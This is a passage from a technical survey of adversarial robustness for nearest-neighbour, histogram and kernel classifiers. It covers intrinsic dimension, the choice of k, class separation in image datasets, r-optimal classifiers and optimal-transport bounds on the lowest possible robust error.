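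The second effect sets in more quickly in higher dimensions. If 60,000 points are spread uniformly over a unit cube, a smaller cube that holds five of them on average has sides of 0.009 in two dimensions, 0.39 in ten and 0.91 in a hundred. Raising k to 500 increases the side to 0.09 in two dimensions and 0.62 in ten. In ten dimensions, the 500 neighbours of an input therefore come from more than half the range of every feature, and η may vary a good deal over that range.

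Real data rarely fill their feature space, and perturbations in directions in which the data do not vary leave k-NN predictions unchanged. If all the training points lie in a flat subspace, moving a test point at right angles to it changes the squared distance to every training point by the same amount, so the order of the neighbours and the vote stay the same for every k. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) summarises a related claim by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell that k-NN is naturally robust under certain assumptions because Voronoi cells extend at right angles to the surface on which the data lie.

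For two-layer networks of rectified linear units, *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves that ordinary training leaves a network more vulnerable in the directions away from the data when there are many such directions. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are instead vulnerable to moves along the data, so their robustness depends on the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary.

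### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension can differ from place to place, and one can estimate it by counting neighbours. In m dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2^m. If a ball of radius 1 around x contains 100 data points and a ball of radius 2 contains 800, the data near x behave as if they were three-dimensional, however many features they have. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) is defined as the limit of t·F′(t)/F(t) as t goes to 0, where F(t) is the probability that a random data point lies within distance t of x. For small t, F(t) is roughly proportional to t raised to the power of the LID.

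When the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is high, a point's neighbours are nearly equidistant from it, so a small move is enough to reorder them. The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour is typically about k^(1/LID) times the distance to the nearest. The 100th neighbour is therefore about ten times as far away as the first if the LID is 2, but only about 26% farther if it is 20 and 5% farther if it is 100.

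Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, turned this into a theorem, which they presented at a conference the following year. The attacker picks a target z that is the k-th nearest neighbour of x and moves x in a straight line towards it, covering a fraction δ of the distance. If

δ ≥ 1 − (2k)^(−2/LID) + ε,

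then for large enough n the target becomes the nearest neighbour of the moved point. Both ranks are expected ones, so "k-th nearest" means that k of the n points would on average lie within that distance.

The proof compares three balls. A ball around x and a ball around z each have probability 1/(2n), so together they hold one training point on average. By elementary geometry, once δ is large enough, some ball around the moved point reaches z and has probability at most 1/n. The LID determines the radii of the two small balls, each about (2k)^(−1/LID) times the distance from x to z, which gives the formula.

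For k = 100, the formula gives δ of about 0.41 at an LID of 20, 0.19 at 50 and 0.10 at 100. The theorem assumes Euclidean distance, a smooth distribution of distances, and an LID that varies continuously near x. It also requires δ to be below 1/2, which holds only if the LID exceeds 2·log₂(2k), or about 15 for k = 100. The theorem therefore does not apply to data of low intrinsic dimension.

Amsaleg and colleagues tested the trend on synthetic Gaussian data, where the LID equals the number of features. They used 2 to 1,000 features, n from 10,000 to a billion points, and k = 1,000. The fraction δ that an attack needed fell as the dimension or n rose. For low and moderate dimensions, δ was mostly below the formula's value, as expected. At around 100 dimensions, δ exceeded that value, which they attribute to n being too small, since the theorem needs a larger sample as the LID grows.

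On a billion image descriptors with 128 features each, only 22 of 10,000 test points needed a larger move than the formula predicts. On neural-network features of ImageNet (about 1.3 million images) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 images), many points needed a larger move than predicted. The required fraction still fell as the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) rose, though more slowly than the formula predicts.

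Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2020), in *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack*, extended the analysis to search engines and other systems that return a ranked list. They considered moving the input towards a target as well as away from it, and ranks in the target's list of neighbours as well as in the input's. Their threshold for raising a point from rank k to rank 1 is 1 − (1/k)^(1/LID).

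Furon (2020), one of the co-authors, later disputed that threshold in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*. He showed that a change of this size does not guarantee success, because the required change is random, and derived its limiting distribution for an attacker who moves a stored point directly towards the query. To raise the point from rank k to rank 1, the attacker has to cover a fraction 1 − B^(1/LID) of the distance, where B follows a Beta(1, k − 1) distribution. For k = 100, a change equal to the threshold succeeds with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%, whatever the LID. The next table gives the threshold and the fraction that succeeds 95% of the time under Furon's distribution.

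| LID | Threshold (37% success) | Fraction for 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The dependence on dimension remains after the correction. Furon compared his distribution with measurements on six datasets, four of which hold a billion vectors each, and found a close fit. The estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) had little to do with the number of features. It was often above 30 for image features with 2,048 coordinates, and often below 5 for three of the collections with about 100 coordinates. The fit was worst where the collection probably contained near-copies or true matches of the query. A few neighbours were then unusually close, and the attacker had to move farther than the model predicts.

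The consequences for classification are weaker than Amsaleg and colleagues suggested in 2016, when they wrote that vulnerability is inevitable as data grow in size and intrinsic dimension, "regardless of the nature of the data". Their theorem is about the ranks of neighbours, not their labels. It implies a risk for a classifier when a point with a different label is among the k nearest for some fixed k. Noisy labels make this likely, since with 10% noise such a point typically appears among the first ten or so. If the classes are separated, the rank of the nearest point from another class grows in proportion to n, and the theorem no longer applies. The perturbation can also be large when data are sparse, because δ is a fraction of the distance to the target. Finally, the experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 measure changes to features, and an attacker who controls only the pixels may not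 be able to produce those changes.

### Choosing k

A first step is to find out whether noise or a shortage of data is keeping the radius small, for example by training on a quarter, a half and all of the data at the same k and measuring the radius each time. If the radius falls as the data grow, noise has probably created pockets of minority labels, and a larger k should help. If it rises, more data will help and a larger k may not.

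Candidates for k can start at a few multiples of ln n and increase from there (ln n is 7.6 for 2,000 points and 11 for 60,000). They should be compared by held-out robust accuracy at the attacker's budget r. Ordinary accuracy can favour a k that is far too small. In the example with η(x) = x, moving from 3-NN to the best possible rule raises accuracy by five points and astuteness by 64. Since attacks tend to get weaker as k rises, each candidate's robustness should be evaluated with both a strong attack and a certificate.

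A large k mostly harms small groups. A class can win a two-class vote only if it has more than k/2 training examples, so if 30 of 500 recorded payments are fraudulent, k-NN with k of 61 or more never outputs "fraud". Small regions can disappear in the same way. If 2,000 points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an interval of width 0.02 whose label differs from its surroundings holds about 40 points, and with any k above about 80 the surrounding label wins throughout the interval. Each of these losses makes the classifier look more robust, and at k = n it predicts the same class for every input.

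It helps to count the training points within r of typical held-out inputs. If there are hundreds, the data are dense enough for pockets to be a threat, and a larger k can outvote them without reaching much beyond r. If there are hardly any, as is common in high dimensions, a larger k mainly brings in distant neighbours and reduces accuracy. Reducing the number of features before the search may then be more worthwhile, but the attacker's budget has to be translated into the new features for the results to be meaningful.

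## When classes are well separated

Noisy labels make k-NN with a fixed k fragile, because pockets of minority labels appear near every input as data accumulate. This cannot happen if labels are certain and the classes lie far apart. A distribution is r-separated if the inputs of each class all lie in their own set and every two of these sets are more than 2r apart.

If the label-0 and label-1 sets are more than 2r apart, a classifier can have astuteness 1 at radius r. One such classifier outputs 1 at every input within r of the label-1 set and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who moves an input from the label-1 set by at most r leaves it within r of that set, so the output is still 1. An input from the label-0 set starts more than 2r from the label-1 set, so after a move of at most r it is still more than r away and the output is still 0.

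This classifier depends on knowing both sets exactly, but a learning method has only examples. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri asked which non-parametric methods approach perfect astuteness as the number of examples grows. Their definition of r-consistency requires the astuteness at any radius below r to approach the best possible astuteness at r. It uses radii below r because the classes may be almost exactly 2r apart, and a method can't place the boundary exactly halfway between them from a finite sample.

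### An accurate histogram that stays fragile

Separation does not make every accurate method robust. In an example from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, half of the points have label 1 and are uniform on [0, 0.25), and the other half have label 0 and are uniform on (0.5, 1]. The classes are 0.25 apart, so the distribution is 0.1-separated. The histogram classifier repeatedly halves the interval from 0 to 1 and soon produces the cell [0.25, 0.5), which never receives a training point. It gives empty cells a default label, here 0.

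The histogram's accuracy tends to 1 as the data grow. But an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can push any label-1 input at or above 0.15 into the empty cell. These inputs make up 40% of the label-1 class and 20% of all inputs, so the astuteness stays at 0.8 however large the sample. If the default label is 1 instead, inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 become vulnerable, and the astuteness is 0.9.

A 1-NN classifier has no default label. Its boundary is the midpoint between the largest training point with label 1 and the smallest with label 0, and this midpoint is close to 0.375. With 50 training points from each class, 1-NN has a more than 99% chance of being astute at radius 0.1 on every input.

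### The weight on distant training points

The classical test of whether a weighted vote becomes accurate is Stone's theorem of 1977. It has three conditions, which have to hold for every distribution:

1. The weighted average of any non-negative function over the training points is, in expectation, at most a constant times the function's ordinary average.
2. For every distance b, the total weight that a random input X gives to training points farther away than b tends to 0 in expectation.
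3. The largest weight on any single training point tends to 0 in expectation.

On r-separated distributions the second condition is enough for accuracy, as Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri point out. The third condition averages out label noise, and here there is none. For robustness they strengthen the second condition so that it holds at every input the attacker can reach. For all distances 0 < a < b, they require

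Each point x′ within distance a of X gives some total weight to training points farther than b from x′. The expected value of the largest such total tends to 0.

They prove that any weighted vote that satisfies this condition on an r-separated distribution is r-consistent there. To see why, suppose x has label 1 and the attacker moves it by at most s < r to x′. Any training point within r of x′ is within r + s < 2r of x, so it also has label 1. The vote at x′ can therefore be wrong only if at least half of its weight is on points farther than r from x′. Setting a = s and b = r in the condition makes this unlikely for all reachable x′ at once.

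The histogram fails because the condition assumes that the weights at every input sum to one. The empty cell has no training points to weight, so the histogram outputs the default label.

For k-NN, the condition holds whenever k/n tends to 0. Suppose a ball of radius r − s around x has probability p > 0. It contains about pn training points, which exceeds k once n is large enough. Every point in the ball is within r of every x′ that the attacker can reach, so all k neighbours of x′ are also within r, and more distant points have weight exactly 0. The argument works for k = 1, so 1-NN is r-consistent when labels are deterministic and classes are separated. For a fixed n, the argument also limits k. If p is 1% and n is 2,000, the ball contains about 20 points, so the argument covers k only up to about 20.

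A kernel classifier gives some weight to every training point, so its kernel has to shrink fast enough for the nearby points to dominate. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri require the bandwidth h to tend to 0 and K(cu)/K(u) to tend to 0 as u grows, for every c above 1. To see why this works, take a slightly smaller ball around x, of radius t < r − s. The pn or so points inside it are within s + t of x′, so their total vote is at least pn·K((s + t)/h). The points farther than r from x′ number at most n, so their total vote is at most n·K(r/h). The ratio of far to near votes is at most

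K(r/h) / (p·K((s + t)/h)).

The sample size cancels, and the ratio tends to 0 as h shrinks because r is larger than s + t. The Gaussian kernel exp(−u²) passes this test, since its ratio K(cu)/K(u) is exp(−(c² − 1)u²). The kernel 1/(1 + u) does not, because its ratio tends to 1/c.

### A kernel that decays too slowly

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also give an example showing that some condition on the kernel is necessary. Every input is either at −1, with label 0 and probability 0.1, or at 1, with label 1 and probability 0.9. Their kernel is exp(−min(u, 0.2)²), which stops shrinking at u = 0.2. When the bandwidth is small, an input at −0.7 is far enough from both groups that every training point gets the same weight, so the classifier predicts label 1, the label of about 90% of the training points. An attacker can therefore change the prediction for an input at −1 by moving it 0.3, although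 the two classes are 2 apart.

This classifier is not accurate, although the paper presents it as accurate but not robust. The kernel never falls below exp(−0.04), or about 0.96. At −1, the near group has a total vote of 0.1 and the far group has 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.86, so the classifier gets −1 wrong even without an attack. Its accuracy is 0.9, and Stone's second condition fails.

The kernel 1/(1 + u) gives a counterexample on the same two points. At −1, the far group's vote shrinks with the bandwidth h, and the classifier is correct once h is below 0.25. At −0.7, the near vote is proportional to 0.1/(h + 0.3) and the far vote to 0.9/(h + 1.7), so the far vote is larger for every h. As h tends to 0, the accuracy is 1, but the boundary tends to a point only 0.2 from −1. With the Gaussian kernel, the boundary tends to the midpoint, at distance 1.

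### The half-moon experiment

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested the theory on finite samples from the Halfmoon dataset, two interlocking crescents in the plane that are 0.1-separated without noise. They trained 1-NN and a histogram on samples of increasing size and measured astuteness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. They used exact attacks on both classifiers, so a weak attack can't explain the results.

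As the sample grew, the astuteness of 1-NN rose to 1, while the histogram's settled at about 0.5. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri suggest that more data makes the cells smaller, so more of the space near the label-1 crescent falls into empty cells, which get the default label 0. The value 0.5 fits this explanation. Noiseless crescents are thin curves, so eventually every input on the label-1 crescent has an empty cell within the allowed perturbation, while the default label protects the label-0 half of the data. The loss is larger than in the one-dimensional example, where only inputs near the end of the interval were exposed. The experiment used one synthetic dataset with two features, a setting where the theory is most likely to hold.

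### Are real image classes separated?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between classes in four image collections. They used exact nearest-neighbour search in ℓ∞, with pixel values between 0 and 1. One of the collections, Restricted ImageNet, groups some of the ImageNet categories into nine classes. A classifier can be perfectly astute at attack radius ε only if differently labelled images are more than 2ε apart.

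| Dataset | Usual attack radius ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between classes, within the training set | Smallest distance between classes, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The classes are well separated in all four datasets once a handful of images are removed. Yang and colleagues dropped three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN, including one that appears twice with different labels. In Restricted ImageNet they dropped three images that appear once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other noisy images.

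Whether classes are well separated depends on the attack radius ε. Some work on MNIST uses ε = 0.3, at which the classes in the training set are still separated. At ε = 0.4 they are not, because two training images of different digits are only 0.737 apart, which is less than 2ε = 0.8, so an attacker can turn both into the same image.

Yang and colleagues use separation to derive a classifier that is both accurate and robust. For each class i, let f_i(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible input of that class, divided by r. The classifier outputs the class with the smallest f_i. At an input of class y, f_y is 0 and every other f_i is at least 2. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by r changes each f_i by at most 1, so no other f_i can fall below f_y. Functions like f_i, whose values change at a limited rate near the data, are called locally Lipschitz.

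This is effectively a 1-NN classifier that stores every possible input instead of a sample. Yang and colleagues note that it differs from 1-NN on any finite training set. They conclude that current training methods, rather than image classification itself, cause the loss of accuracy that usually comes with robust training. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes work that supports this conclusion by estimating the minimum adversarial risk on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from the distance between the class distributions, and finding it lower than the error of the best defences.

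These distances were measured on samples, though, and the smallest distance between classes can only shrink or stay the same as a sample grows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying distributions may come closer than the images they measured, but argue that such close pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets. They also warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025), the newest work of this kind, computes the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier could have on a sample of MNIST. The risk rises with the attacker's budget under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. This does not settle how close the classes come, because the sample has only 50 images of each of four digits, far too few to contain the closest pairs.

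### From "a robust classifier exists" to "it can be learned"

A second experiment by Yang and colleagues weakens the inference that classes can be learned because they are well separated. They gave the images random labels and measured the distances again to show that real classes are farther apart than arbitrary groups. The table gives distances from test images to the nearest training image with a different label.

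| Dataset | Smallest, true labels | Smallest, random labels | Mean, true labels | Mean, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.290 | 0.990 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.098 | 0.479 | 0.475 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.274 | 0.271 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.483 |

The smallest distances between classes shrink with random labels, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they stay above 2ε, including within the training sets, where they are 0.231 and 0.125 respectively. By the same proof, a perfectly astute classifier exists for these randomly labelled images. No method could learn it from the training set, because random training labels carry no information about the test labels.

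Separation is easy to satisfy partly because ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel that differs most, so two images of the same digit can be as far apart as images of different digits.

The mean distances suggest that this is common. With ten random labels, nine in ten training images have a different label from a given test image, so the "random labels" column is close to the distance to the nearest image of any kind. On CIFAR-10 that distance averages about 0.475, and the distance to the nearest image of another class averages 0.479. Under ℓ∞, images of an object's own class are therefore hardly closer than images of other classes. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) distinguishes r-separation from clustering, which requires examples of the same class to be close together. Data can be r-separated without being clustered, because an input can be far from every other class and just as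 far from its own.

1-NN needs both separation between classes and a nearby training point with the same label as the input. On r-separated data, the nearest point with a different label is at a distance D > 2r, so by the triangle-inequality certificate, 1-NN is robust at radius ε if a training point with the same label lies within 2(r − ε) of the input. For a typical CIFAR-10 image with D = 0.479 and ε = 0.031, the certificate requires an image with the same label within D − 2ε = 0.417, but the nearest image of any label is usually farther away.

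Neural networks show the same gap between the existence of a robust classifier and learning one from the training data. To show that standard networks can represent a robust classifier, Yang and colleagues trained some with access to the test images and their labels. Under a ten-step gradient attack, these networks had robust test accuracies of 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. Without access to the test set, the most robust CIFAR-10 network in their main comparison had a robust accuracy of 48.58% on test images and about 91% on training images. Dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, raised the test figure to 52.32%. Yang and colleagues treat the remaining gap as a failure to generalise. The networks trained with access to the test set show that the architecture is large enough, but they do not show that the training images contain the necessary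 information.

Even when classes are well separated, any learner may need a very large sample to be accurate. For example, inputs with 10 features might fall in tiny clusters, one at every point whose coordinates are all 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with each cluster's label set by a coin toss. There are 5¹⁰ clusters, or about 9.8 million. Neighbouring clusters are about 0.25 apart in ℓ∞, so the distribution is r-separated for r = 0.12 and a perfectly astute classifier exists. A million examples cover about a tenth of the clusters, and a learner can only guess on the rest. Its expected accuracy is at most about 55%, and its astuteness is no higher.

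The same number applies to 1-NN when a class fills its region smoothly. If r = 0.15 and ε = 0.1, the certificate requires a training point with the same label within 0.1 of the input. Suppose one class fills a 10-dimensional unit cube. Each training point covers a smaller cube with sides of 0.2, so covering the unit cube takes five points along each axis, or 5¹⁰ (about 10 million) in all, arranged in a perfect grid. A random sample of the same size leaves at least 37% of the cube uncovered. The r-consistency theorem still holds, but the "large enough" sample it requires is tens of millions of examples for 10 features.

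Stronger assumptions can reduce the number of examples needed. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies classes that a flat boundary separates with a margin of r on each side, where r is also the attacker's budget. For some such distributions, a learner needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε to reach a robust error rate of ε, where d is the number of features. Learning a classifier that is accurate but not necessarily robust takes fewer. If the margin is r + γ, the number of examples for robust learning no longer has to grow with d. How far the separation exceeds the attacker's budget therefore matters as much as the separation itself, as in the 1-NN condition 2(r − ε), where ε is the attacker's budget.

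### Data on low-dimensional surfaces

Images may vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and the covering argument is less severe if they do. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model each class as a manifold, a smooth surface of some dimension m in a space with d features. Their attacker can move any point of the surface by up to ε, so a robust classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around each surface. Let the surfaces be 2r apart. If every point of a surface has a training point of its class within δ, 1-NN is right in the whole tube as long as

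δ ≤ 2(r − ε).

The proof uses the same argument as the certificate. A point in the tube is at most ε + δ from a training point with the same label and at least 2r − ε from the other class.

The number of training points this takes depends on m. Covering a flat m-dimensional patch with sides of length L takes a grid of (L√m/(2δ))^m points. For L = 10 and δ = 1, that is 50 points when m = 2 and about a trillion when m = 10. These counts are the same whether the space has 20 features or 20,000.

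Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare 1-NN with an idealised version of adversarial training, in which a neural network learns from perturbed copies of the training points. They assume that the network is right within r of every training point and could do anything elsewhere. This learner needs δ ≤ r − ε, which means a training set twice as fine as 1-NN needs. They also compare the two on a pair of parallel flat m-dimensional patches at distance 2. An input at height ε above its own patch can be √(ε² + δ²) from the nearest training point of its own class and as close as 2 − ε to one of the other class. So 1-NN needs δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε), and the idealised learner needs δ ≤ √(1 − ε²). The idealised learner therefore needs 2^m/(1 + ε)^(m/2) times as many training points, which is at least 2^(m/2) times as many. For m = 10 and ε = 0.5, the factor is about 135.

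This is because the Voronoi cells of dense training points extend perpendicular to the surface, so each point's label also applies to the tube above and below it. By contrast, balls around the training points cover a share of the tube that shrinks roughly like (2π/(d − m))^(m/2) as d − m grows.

The theorem is sound, but the design of the accompanying experiments favours 1-NN. In one, the data lie on two parallel planes, and adversarially trained networks become less robust as the number of features grows, while 1-NN is perfect at every attack size. Each plane has 225 training points on the same grid, so every training point has another directly opposite it on the other plane. This makes the 1-NN boundary the midplane, however sparse the grid. The networks did not match 1-NN even with 6,498 training points.

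On MNIST, 1-NN kept 78% accuracy at an ℓ∞ size of 0.5 on images made to fool an adversarially trained network, whose own accuracy fell to 0%. This transfer test can overstate the robustness of 1-NN because the images were not made to fool it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report that 1-NN was fooled by an attack that moves an image away from neighbours of its own class and towards those of other classes, and the exact attack often fools it with far smaller changes. They observe that the images that fool 1-NN begin to look like the other digit, and argue that its boundary is closer to a human's. That is a fair defence for large changes, where the digit itself may have changed, but much less so for changes of 0.1 per pixel.

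The certificate and the tube theorem assume that the classifier searches by the same distance that limits the attacker. A good boundary for one distance can be poor for another, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show with two concentric spheres. For radii 1 and 3 in 784 dimensions, the classes are 2 apart in ℓ2 but only 0.07 apart in ℓ∞. The best boundary against ℓ2 attacks is the sphere of radius 2, at distance 1 from both classes, while their formula places the best boundary against ℓ∞ attacks within about 0.1 of the inner sphere in ℓ2 distance. So the large ℓ∞ separation of MNIST does not guarantee that a 1-NN classifier that searches by ℓ2 is robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

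Khoury and Hadfield-Menell later tested the Voronoi picture more directly on real images by training neural networks on perturbed images from anywhere in a training point's Voronoi cell, not only from a ball around it. On MNIST, the resulting network was about as robust as a standard adversarially trained network up to ε = 0.3, the perturbation size used to train the standard one. At ε = 0.4 it kept 76.3% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for the standard network, though these figures are for gradient attacks only. On CIFAR-10 the two networks had the same accuracy averaged over attack sizes, and the Voronoi version was less accurate on unaltered images. This fits the distances above, since a CIFAR-10 image's nearest neighbour often belongs to another class, and the image's label is then wrong for part of its cell.

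## The best possible robust classifier when classes overlap

On r-separated data, the best possible astuteness at radius r is 1, and 1-NN approaches it as the sample grows. When labels are noisy or classes lie within 2r of each other, no classifier reaches 1, so a learning method needs another target. The Bayes classifier is the usual target for accuracy, but it can be a poor one for robustness because it may place boundaries close to most of the data to gain a little accuracy.

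### An example with three groups of inputs

Suppose inputs occur at only three positions on a line. Position 0 has probability 0.3 and position 2 has probability 0.4, and inputs at both always have label 1. Position 1 has probability 0.3, and inputs there have label 1 40% of the time. The attacker can move an input by up to r = 0.6.

The Bayes classifier outputs 1, 0 and 1 at the three positions, with accuracy 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.88. Its accuracy does not depend on its output between them. If the boundaries are at the midpoints, 0.5 and 1.5, every input is 0.5 from a boundary, which is less than r = 0.6, so the attacker can flip every prediction. Predicting 0 only strictly between 0.6 and 1.4 protects positions 0 and 2, which raises astuteness to 0.7. No other placement does better, because position 1 is less than 2r = 1.2 from both of the others, so a classifier with the Bayes labels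 cannot protect it together with either of them.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Astuteness at r = 0.3 | Astuteness at r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes labels, boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Bayes labels, boundaries at 0.6 and 1.4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Always output 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Always outputting 1 lowers accuracy by 0.06 and is the best choice at r = 0.6. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes this trade-off in general. Up to constant factors, it splits a classifier's robust error in excess of the Bayes error into its ordinary excess error and the probability that an input lies within r of a point with a different prediction. These two parts are 0 and 1 for the Bayes labels with midpoint boundaries, and 0.06 and 0 for the constant classifier.

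### The r-optimal classifier

Yang and colleagues defined the r-optimal classifier in their 2020 paper on non-parametric methods by choosing a region of inputs for each label instead of a label for each input. For labels 1 to C, they look for regions S₁, …, S_C that maximise

Σⱼ P(x is in Sⱼ and y = j),

subject to every two regions being at least 2r apart. The r-optimal classifier outputs j at every input within r of Sⱼ, and its output elsewhere is arbitrary.

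The proof that no classifier has higher astuteness takes four steps:

1. For any classifier f, let Sⱼ(f) be the inputs that f labels j with a robustness radius of at least r. The astuteness of f is the sum above, evaluated on these regions.
2. The regions Sⱼ(f) are always at least 2r apart. If u in one region and v in another were closer than 2r, their midpoint would be less than r from both, and f would have to give it two labels.
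3. The regions of any classifier are therefore a permitted choice in the maximisation, so its astuteness is at most the maximum.
4. The r-optimal classifier reaches the maximum, because every input in Sⱼ keeps label j under every change smaller than r.

The paper's definition assigns label j to points up to and including distance r from its region, so a point halfway between two regions exactly 2r apart gets two labels. Assigning the label only at distances below r fixes this. The proof still works, because a robustness radius of at least r does not require the prediction to stay the same under a change of exactly r.

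In the three-position example, putting position 1 in the label-0 region gives 0.18 and keeps the other two positions out of the label-1 region. Leaving position 1 out of both regions gives 0.7. Putting all three positions in the label-1 region gives 0.82, the maximum. Adversarial pruning performs the same maximisation on a training sample.

The proof assumes that a best choice of regions exists. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved that, for two classes, some classifier attains the lowest possible robust error under mild conditions. These conditions hold when an attacker can move an input anywhere within a fixed distance.

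### When there is more than one optimum

The r-optimal classifier need not be unique, as Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri noted in 2020. In their example, η oscillates rapidly around 1/2. At r = 0.1, a classifier that uses both labels robustly must leave a gap of at least 0.2 between the regions it robustly labels 0 and 1, and it loses far more astuteness in that gap than it can gain by following the oscillation. Always outputting 1 and always outputting 0 are both r-optimal, with astuteness 1/2, although they disagree on every input.

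Other ties are harmless. In the three-position example, every r-optimal classifier outputs 1 within 0.6 of each position, so two of them can differ only at inputs below −0.6 or above 2.6, which no attack reaches. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of tie by defining when optimal classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy. If A₁ and A₂ are the sets of inputs that two optimal classifiers label 1, the classifiers are equivalent in this sense when every set that contains the intersection of A₁ and A₂ and lies within their union is also optimal. The two constant classifiers fail this test because the intersection is empty and the union is the whole space, so every set would have to be optimal, and most are not.

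The distinction affects training because learning algorithms usually minimise a smooth substitute for the number of errors, such as the logistic loss. For a broad family of substitutes, including every convex one, the paper states that minimising the substitute loss under attack also minimises the robust error if and only if all optimal classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy.

### The lowest robust error as a matching problem

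Two examples with different labels conflict if they lie within 2r of each other. An attacker can move both to the same point, so any classifier is astute on at most one of them. The conflict graph of a finite set of examples has an edge between every such pair. If a set of 1,000 examples contains 120 conflicting pairs that share no examples, every classifier fails on at least 120 examples, so its robust error is at least 12%.

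The best bound of this kind comes from the largest matching, meaning the largest collection of conflicting pairs that share no examples. With two labels, the bound is exact. By Kőnig's theorem on bipartite graphs, the largest matching contains as many pairs as the smallest set of examples whose removal ends all conflicts, and a classifier can be astute on all the examples that remain.

For a whole distribution, the matching pairs up probability instead of examples. Let the two classes be equally likely, and pair the inputs of one class with those of the other in the way that leaves the smallest share of pairs more than 2r apart. Call that share D. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the lowest robust error is

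R = (1 − D)/2.

D is an optimal transport cost, the least cost of moving one distribution onto another when moves of up to 2r cost 0 and longer moves cost 1. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gave a simpler proof of the same formula. At r = 0, only pairs at the same position have zero cost, and the formula gives the Bayes error.

The same check works for the three-position example, although its classes are not equally likely. The label-0 inputs are all at position 1 and have total probability 0.18. Without an attacker, they can be matched only with the label-1 inputs at position 1, which have probability 0.12, so the Bayes error is 0.12. At r = 0.6, the label-1 inputs at positions 0 and 2 are also close enough, so all 0.18 can be matched. The lowest robust error is therefore 0.18, which agrees with the best astuteness of 0.82.

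No classifier beats guessing if D = 0, which happens when the two classes can be paired off completely within 2r. Suppose all label-1 inputs are at 0, label-0 inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the classes are equally likely. At r = 0.25, half of the label-0 inputs are within 2r of 0, so D is 0.5 and the lowest robust error is 0.25. At r = 0.5, D is 0 and the error is 0.5. Pydi and Jog use this example with r = 0.75 and report a lowest error of 3/8, but their formula gives 1/2.

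The example compares two attackers. One can move each input by up to r. The other can move inputs by r on average, so it can move some farther than r if it moves others less. At r = 0.25, the second attacker can move both classes onto the uniform distribution between 0 and 0.5, which forces an error of 0.5 instead of 0.25. The second attacker can make any move the first can, so a lower bound on the error under the first attacker also holds for the second, but it may be too low.

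With three or more labels, pairwise matching is no longer exact. Suppose three examples with different labels lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and r is 0.55. Every two examples conflict, so a classifier can be astute on only one of the three, and its robust error is at least 2/3. A matching can contain only one pair, so it gives a lower bound of only 1/3. Randomness helps because no point lies within 0.55 of all three corners. A classifier that chooses with equal probability between the labels of two corners wherever both are within 0.55 has an expected robust error of 1/2. For problems with many classes, García Trillos and co-workers replaced pairwise matching with multimarginal optimal transport, which matches inputs from several classes at once.

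### Overlapping Gaussian classes

Bhagoji and colleagues exactly solved the case where two equally likely classes have Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. The attacker's best strategy is to shift every point in one class by a fixed vector z and every point in the other by −z, choosing z within the budget so that the distributions overlap as much as possible. The best defence is the linear classifier that best separates the shifted distributions.

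If the covariance is the identity and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget r, the attacker's best shift z moves each coordinate of the mean μ towards 0 by r, or to 0 if the coordinate's absolute value is at most r, which erases that feature. The lowest robust error is Q(‖μ − z‖), where ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 length and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

As an illustration, take one strong feature with mean 1 and 100 weak features with mean 0.2 each, and set r = 0.2.

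| Classifier | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier, using all 101 features | 1.3% | 36.0% |
| r-optimal classifier, using only the strong feature | 15.9% | 21.2% |

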